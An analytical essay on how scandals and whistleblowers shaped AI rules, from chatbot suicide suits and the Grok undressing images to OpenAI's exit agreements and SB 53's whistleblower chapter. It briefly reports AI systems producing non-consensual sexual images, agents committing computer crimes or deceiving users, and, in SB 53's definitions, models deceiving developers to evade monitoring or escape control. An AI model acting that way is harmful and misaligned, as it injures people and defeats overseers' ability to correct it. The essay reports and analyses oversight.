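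Logs are also much better evidence about one case than about how common a harm is. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute made this point at a conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. He said that getting enough evidence to act on social media had taken whistleblowers and internal studies, and that it would be even harder for chatbots because the conversations are usually private and one-to-one. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports his view that researchers need to learn how often children ask chatbots about self-harm and how the systems respond. Otherwise, Strait said, "we will be left with horrible cases" and arguments about whether anyone could have prevented them.

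### From Meta's guidelines to California's SB 243

The chatbot episode produced one fully damning document, though it came from Meta and concerned a different harm. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and Reuters reported that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Facebook had a stronger defence against Haugen's disclosures in 2021 because the meaning of its research on teenagers was more open to argument than a written permission.

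Washington reacted quickly. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which allows it to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. A company has to answer such an order but does not have to change its product, so the orders were standing authority at work and not a new rule. (The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI belong to a separate inquiry.)

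Five days later, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee with Adam Raine's father, Matthew, and an anonymous mother from Texas. Garcia told senators that the law should hold companies responsible if they "knowingly design harmful AI technologies that kill kids", according to *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases*. The following month, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal to ban AI companions for minors.

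The states acted sooner. In May 2025 New York passed a law, as part of its budget, requiring operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 followed on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

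SB 243 puts no agency in charge of supervising chatbots. It lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement depends on families finding lawyers. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought this might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. SB 243 looks a little like the 1965 cigarette labelling law, which also came quickly and mainly required companies to warn people.

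The exposures of August and September 2025 only partly explain why SB 243 passed. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January, three months after Garcia sued, and it had passed the state senate before the Raines sued or Reuters saw Meta's rules. Garcia campaigned for it. Most likely, her case helped to start the bill, and the Raine suit and the Meta document then made it awkward to oppose in its last weeks. The thalidomide scandal had helped Kefauver's existing drug bill in the same way.

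Companies also made changes of their own. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, which is more than SB 243 requires. Such changes may protect more children than the law does, but companies can reverse them at any time.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Musk's social media platform, could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person with a short instruction, and many asked it to remove the person's clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) puts the group's estimate for images of children at 20,000, while *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,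 2026) puts it at 23,000 or more. The victims ranged from private citizens to film stars and the First Lady of the United States, according to reporting collected in Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*.

X defended itself by saying that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). This familiar social media defence blames the users and treats the company as only a host, but it fits badly here because X's own product had made the pictures. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

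By then regulators were already involved. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (Jahangir, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, 2026). Ireland's data protection authority followed on 17 February, and Spain's government asked prosecutors to look into X, Meta and TikTok (Cyprus Mail, *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Indonesia and Malaysia also responded.

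No regulator had moved this fast on Instagram, but regulators' existing powers achieved less than that speed suggested. Andrews reports in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* that Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission's platforms unit, told members of the European Parliament in January that companies rarely contest whether content is illegal. He said investigations are slow because companies contest whether the Commission has followed the correct procedure. Ofcom was still posting updates on its investigation in October 2026, nine months after opening it, and in December Vergnolle described the Commission's case as a test that the Digital Services Act had yet to pass.

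Britain moved more quickly because it had already passed a law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, making it a crime to create such images. The government brought the relevant part into force in January. The United States had acted even earlier, with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Neither law was a response to Grok, though the scandal led Britain to bring its new offence into force sooner.

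### How far Grok caused the European ban

The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibited certain uses of AI but not sexual deepfakes. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed in March 2026 that the Act did not prohibit even apps for generating child abuse imagery.

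The timing strongly suggests that Grok prompted the ban. On 15 January, a day after X restricted the chatbot, 57 members of the European Parliament from the centre-right to the far left demanded a ban on AI nudity apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Two parliamentary committees backed a ban in March by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text in early May. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) described the ban as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

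There are reasons to hesitate before attributing the EU's ban on nudification apps to Grok. Such apps had been causing scandals for years (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). The Greens in the European Parliament claim the ban as their own initiative (Greens/EFA, *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, 2026). The law's justification for the ban refers to the "widespread use" of such systems, and the law does not name Grok (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

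One of those older scandals is the best evidence that Grok mattered. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, fake nude pictures of girls in Spain caused an outcry. The victims were identifiable and the harm was as easy to understand as it would be in 2026, but no ban followed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Andrews that member states regarded bans as "almost toxic" and that only a "massive cross-country scandal" would have made them consider this one. Grok caused such a scandal. The earlier apps came from obscure companies, while Grok belonged to the richest man in the world and ran on a platform that every politician in Brussels knew.

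Timing also helped. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Legislators who wanted a ban could add it to a bill already in progress, which governments were anxious to finish before August, when rules on high-risk AI systems would otherwise take effect. Without the omnibus, a ban would have needed a separate Commission proposal and might have taken years. It seems that the Grok scandal caused the ban to pass in 2026, that the omnibus made this possible, and that campaigners had supplied the idea.

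The same package postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through Parliament, welcoming it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The scandal therefore added one prohibition to a law that otherwise loosened AI regulation.

The ban was also easier to pass than to enforce. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification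 sites were still reachable. Fines are less of a threat to an anonymous website, which lacks the European offices and revenue that a large company like X could lose.

### Months to a rule, and the four conditions

The table shows the number of months between each exposure and the rule that followed. The connection is weakest in the first row, because Garcia's suit was at most one of the New York governor's reasons for proposing that law.

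| Exposure | Rule | Months to adoption | Months to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia suit, October 2024 | New York's AI companion law | 7 | 12 |
| Garcia suit, October 2024 | California's SB 243 | 12 | 14 |
| Reuters on Meta's guidelines, August 2025 | California's SB 243 | 2 | 4½ |
| Grok images, late December 2025 | EU ban on nudification systems | 6 | 11 |

These intervals are close to the roughly 11 months between the discovery of thalidomide's birth defects and the new drug law, and much shorter than the 15 years that tobacco took.

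Both episodes had identifiable victims and a harm that was easy to understand. The parents who testified could name a child and describe the conversations. A fake nude picture of a child needs even less explanation. It also avoids the problem of causation that complicates the suicide cases, because the harm is the picture itself, which Grok made.

Damning internal documents seem to have mattered less. The Meta guidelines came too late to prompt SB 243, and no leaked memo played a visible part in the European ban. Grok's output appeared publicly on X, where anyone could count it. A company's private records are most valuable when outsiders cannot otherwise see what its product does, as with nicotine research or a teenager's chats, and add little when the evidence is already public.

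These cases fit less well with the argument that standing authority largely determines the pace of regulation. European regulators had real powers and opened cases within weeks, but legislators finished a new law before the regulators finished their cases. California had no chatbot regulator and still passed a law within a year of Garcia's suit. Perhaps a legislature can act quickly without an expert agency when the measure is simple, such as a warning, a protocol or a ban on one obviously vile use. The tobacco bill had to create a permanent system for regulating a whole industry, and there the lack of standing authority caused a long delay.

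Both episodes also involved children, which may explain more than any of the four conditions. At the IAPP conference, Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, spoke of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicted that "more incidents will lead to more regulation" if companies seemed slow to reduce the risks. This was a judgement rather than a finding, but the details of the laws support it. SB 243 has extra protections for minors, and Kokalari's speech in favour of the omnibus mentioned child abuse material but not deepfakes of adult women, though Grok's victims included far more women than children. Lee's experiments suggested that stories about particular families do little to move the general public, but legislators apparently respond to them more, at least when the families have lost a child.

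### Whether these rules reach catastrophic risk

On their face, these rules do not address risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. A company could comply fully with SB 243 and still release a model that helps someone make such a weapon. The European ban is just as narrow. It covers non-consensual realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, and child sexual abuse material. The regulation excludes cartoons, medical images and consensual uses.

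The ban covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers general-purpose systems if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against that outcome. Safeguards are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably effective, even against users who try to get around them without substantially modifying the system. A developer can therefore break the law because of what strangers could foreseeably do with its model, before any victim comes forward. A law against models that give useful help with weapons could follow the same pattern, but checking compliance would be much harder. An official can test for fake nudes with a photograph and a one-sentence prompt, while testing whether a model could help to start an epidemic requires specialists, secrecy and a good deal of judgement.

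Events in Brussels in May 2026 suggest how differently politicians treat the two kinds of harm. In the week that negotiators agreed on the nudification ban, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about the danger that advanced AI posed to cybersecurity. They were concerned about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that they asked for a revision of the EU's cybersecurity rules. The Commission replied that its AI Office would be able to demand access to such models once its enforcement powers, already granted by the 2024 Act, began in August. The EU thus agreed on a new prohibition for sexual images in about six months, but responded to concerns about a more dangerous capability by pointing to existing law. The comparison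 is a little unfair, since Mythos had not yet visibly hurt anyone and the existing powers may prove adequate.

Anger about injured users may extend to the wider risks through lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI in coordinated but separate cases, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge, which states had also used against Meta, is that the company called its product safe when it was not. Most of the examples concern suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, often with children as the victims. But the complaints also describe AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, citing OpenAI's own admissions about a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. They draw on warnings from whistleblowers too.

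Consumer protection law addresses such dangers only indirectly. It punishes companies for misleading customers, so a frontier developer that admitted its models were dangerous would have little to fear from it. Any settlement would bind only OpenAI, as the states' agreement in August bound only Meta. Even so, Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that claim survives, the state could use it to obtain internal testing records in a case that began largely with harm to children.

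## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

The families who sued OpenAI relied on records of what its product had told their children. An earlier leak, in May 2024, came from inside the company and concerned its staff contracts. A damning document came out within days, and two weeks later a group of current and former employees tried to shift attention to the dangers of AI itself.

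### What the exit papers required

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time, and technology workers normally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a story for the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI was threatening to take it back. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

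The story came out on 17 May, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable AI resigned, at first with almost no explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left, had refused to sign the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million.

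On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. Under their terms, people had 60 days to sign before their equity lapsed, but in at least two cases OpenAI set a deadline of seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing could affect their equity. Another hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then told this person that without a signature they could not take part in the occasional share sales it organises. Staff can usually sell their shares only at these sales, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The person would have kept their equity but might never have been able to sell it.

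### OpenAI's retreat

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) quotes him calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

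Documents that Vox published four days later made this hard to believe. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers threatening people's equity. Altman's signature was on the founding documents, dated April 2023, of the company that manages staff equity. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, but OpenAI did not explain how it got there without his knowledge.

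On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released former employees from promises they had already made, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably matters most for people senior enough to have negotiated a promise in return. OpenAI made no firm commitment about the share sales, saying only that former employees had historically been able to take part and that it did not expect this to change.

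Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees had asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old agreements, they could have lost their equity for such public criticism.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The agreements may also have been illegal. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the agency. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyers asked the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, for swift and aggressive enforcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

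The lawyers listed four violations, which two Democrats in Congress later quoted in a letter to Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The promise not to criticise OpenAI made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the payments that Congress had created to reward people for reporting. The lawyers argued that OpenAI's reforms in May were no reason to drop the matter, because the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording.

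The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements since then, but it often investigates in private and may have done so here. It had already opened a separate civil inquiry after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". According to a summary of press reports by the American Bankruptcy Institute, SEC officials in New York asked senior people at OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

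An agency with standing authority, the SEC, was therefore involved from the start. It could have protected an employee who reported that OpenAI was misleading investors, but it had no authority over whether a model was safe to release. Frances Haugen met the same limit when she took her Facebook documents to the SEC in 2021. Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, tried to address this gap by arguing in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that without information from insiders the government could not police AI properly and would be "risking catastrophic disaster".

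### The letter of 4 June 2024

Between the Vox stories and the letter to Gensler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven of the 13 gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Three of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

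Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, so the letter is better evidence about that company than about the industry. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, although OpenAI had announced its change of policy twelve days earlier.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mainly protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the dangers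 that worried the signatories were not yet covered by any law.

Whistleblower law offers the least protection to people who reveal harmful conduct that is still legal. This is awkward for exposure-driven regulation in general, because that is where new rules are most useful. The law may protect an engineer who reports a factory for dumping toxic waste, because dumping is an offence, but an engineer who thought in 2024 that a new model gave too much help with biological weapons usually had no offence to report.

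The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an appropriate independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
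3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous process exists they should try it first. Until then, they should remain free to report their concerns to the public.

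The request about confidential information goes much further than the others. A company that agreed to it would give up its right to punish some leaks, and it is unclear who would decide that the other processes had failed. A leaked account of a dangerous capability might also help somebody misuse it. The signatories partly addressed this by requiring employees to use an anonymous channel first, so a company could prevent most public leaks by building a good channel.

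### Thin allegations

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article accompanying the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the signatories might have offered few specifics because their agreements prevented them from saying more.

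The complaint about Microsoft turned out to be largely right. Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft first denied, then admitted, testing the model in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The company had publicly denied something that insiders knew to be true. But nobody could identify anyone the early release had hurt, and the episode led to a question in a letter from Congress rather than a scandal.

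The restrictions excuse the letter's lack of detail, though perhaps not completely. OpenAI had released most former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, but not from their duty to keep its secrets. Merrell Williams and Haugen had both copied company documents despite similar duties. The 2024 signatories chose to ask for permission first, which was more responsible and much less likely to cause an uproar.

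### Which requests OpenAI has met

By 2026 OpenAI had gone further on the right to criticise than on the letter's other requests, and it had made that change before the letter appeared. It had also partly met the request for an anonymous channel. On 31 July 2024 it told a group of senators that it had opened an "Integrity Line" in March, also before the letter, where staff could raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. The signatories wanted a process that reached regulators and an independent body as well as the board, with anonymity that employees could verify, and a company hotline falls short of that.

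On open criticism, OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook now prohibited retaliation against people who raised issues and made clear that they could report to any government agency. The signatories also wanted employees to be able to speak to the public. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the request about confidential information. California's SB 53 has since given whistleblowers some legal protection, although *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

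Outsiders can hardly check whether a company keeps a promise not to retaliate. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. Either account could be true. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that colleagues considering speaking up will notice.

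### What followed in Congress

A letter from five senators on 22 July 2024 prompted OpenAI's account of its hotline and handbook. On 1 August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and the number of SEC investigations the company had faced. He cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests for GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself.

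A week later, Warren and Trahan sent the most searching of these letters. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. They also asked which document would take precedence if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted, and requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures. They noted that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised concerns publicly only after a product was released. A company can ignore such questions from members of Congress unless a committee issues a subpoena.

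On 17 September 2024 Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on insiders' views of AI. He thought it plausible that somebody could build AGI in as little as three years. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said the company's new o1 model was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He accepted that OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests for such abilities, but said it had repeatedly put product releases ahead of rigour.

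In his most concrete claim, Saunders told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously. Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for those who used it, and mandatory third-party testing before and after release. He also supported an independent oversight body, which Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed.

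None of this had produced a federal law by late 2026. In May 2025 Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would address the signatories' main complaint by protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations. Grassley justified the bill by pointing to restrictive agreements at AI companies, and 22 groups backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But LegisLetter's guide *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. Trahan has since worked on a broader AI bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced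 AI.

### Why the contracts caused more trouble than the warning

The exit agreements came close to meeting all four conditions. Kokotajlo was an identifiable victim, at least of a threat to his savings. Executives had signed the papers, including one who had just said he knew nothing about the clause. Anyone who has had a job can understand an employer threatening to take back someone's pay, and the SEC had authority over part of the matter. OpenAI gave way in six days, but it made a promise rather than accepting a binding rule, and its quick response removed the grievance that might have led to such a rule.

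The letter of 4 June met hardly any of the conditions. The signatories named no one injured by a frontier model and released no record of a concealed danger. They offered informed opinion, which makes most of them public critics rather than whistleblowers in the stricter sense. Saunders came closer when he told the Senate about the security weaknesses, but he brought no document and nobody had shown that a theft took place. The letter also started from the premise that there was no standing authority.

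The letter partly met the condition of graspable harm. The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". Extinction is easy to understand, but how a chatbot company might cause it is hard to explain briefly, and the letter did not include an explanation.

### Whether openness about risk protects the companies

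Another reason the warning had so little effect may be that frontier developers had already given much of it themselves. Piper noted that a recruitment page for the OpenAI team that fell apart in May 2024 said superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AI models could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". Google DeepMind wrote the same year that future systems might help develop weapons or take harmful actions without anyone intending it. The signatories cited the companies' own statements as evidence that the risks were real.

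The tobacco companies had assured the public that cigarettes were safe, so an internal paper on the dangers of smoking showed that they had lied. OpenAI had already warned of human extinction on its website, and a leaked memo with the same warning would have shown only that the company believed what it said publicly.

This explanation accounts for the weak response to general warnings but works less well for the companies' claims about their own conduct. The companies had been candid that the technology was dangerous, but they had also assured the public that they were handling it carefully. In 2024 alone, insiders or reporters challenged OpenAI's statements about its security and its chief executive's statement about the exit agreements, and Microsoft had to withdraw its denial about Bing. Warren and Trahan based their letter on what they called a "discrepancy between your public comments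 and reports of OpenAI's actions".

A document about catastrophic risk could still be damning, but it would have to show that a company knew a particular safeguard had failed while telling the public that it worked. That would be easier to understand than a dispute about the distant future, because the question would be whether the company told the truth about something that had already happened.

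Openness also has a drawback for the companies, because critics can quote their admissions. Kohn used OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's warnings to argue that the SEC should act urgently. Critics of AI companies can start from a danger that the companies concede, without first spending decades proving it, as the tobacco industry's critics did because manufacturers denied the danger. However, the concession has little consequence for AI companies while no law depends on it.

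Admitting a general danger is also much easier than reporting a particular failure. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Records of failed safeguards will therefore probably stay private unless an insider releases them. The signatories of the 2024 letter released no such records, if the companies had any at the time.

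## The whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53

In 2024, employees of frontier AI developers had little legal protection for disclosing a record of a failed safeguard unless it revealed a breach of the law. California partly changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a short chapter on whistleblowers.

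### What the law requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and none may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million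 per violation, which apply only to large developers.

These duties matter to whistleblowers as much as the act's whistleblower chapter does, because they change what counts as a breach of the law. In 2024 a company that released a model without following its own safety policy usually broke no law, but a large frontier developer that ignores its published framework now violates SB 53. The developer also violates the act if it makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The tobacco papers were damning because they contradicted the companies' public claims. An internal record that contradicts a developer's public claims about catastrophic risk can therefore be evidence in a lawsuit by the state.

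### Who may report what, and to whom

The whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protects "covered employees". These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property loss
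- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The definition mentions no job titles. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the closest legal analysis of the chapter, notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the list includes stolen weights. A narrow reading would cover only the team responsible for catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between them, and the legislature's instruction to interpret the act liberally favours the broad reading.

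A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

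SB 53 does not define "specific and substantial danger". The word "specific" probably excludes general warnings such as the list of risks in the 2024 right-to-warn letter. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and no one has to have been hurt already. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from a predicted catastrophe, employees can raise only problems that have already caused injury or death. The newspaper appears to have confused the list of incidents that determines who counts as a covered employee with the separate list of what that employee may report.

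Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. State law already requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. It is unclear whether a "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

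Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel in "good faith", which is a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" needed for protection from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone who meets only the lower standard would have no claim under the chapter if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously.

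Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either by keeping a notice on display or by sending them a written notice each year and having them acknowledge it.

The chapter's protections for employees are strongest once a dispute reaches court. An employee need only show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. The chapter does not list back pay or damages among its remedies, but it preserves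 those available under other state laws.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

### Whether the law protects all staff

Commentators disagree about how many people these clauses protect. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide from a legal publisher, describes protections for frontier developers' employees in general. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* says companies must notify all employees of their rights, although the statute requires notice only to covered employees. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that only employees in a narrow safety role are protected.

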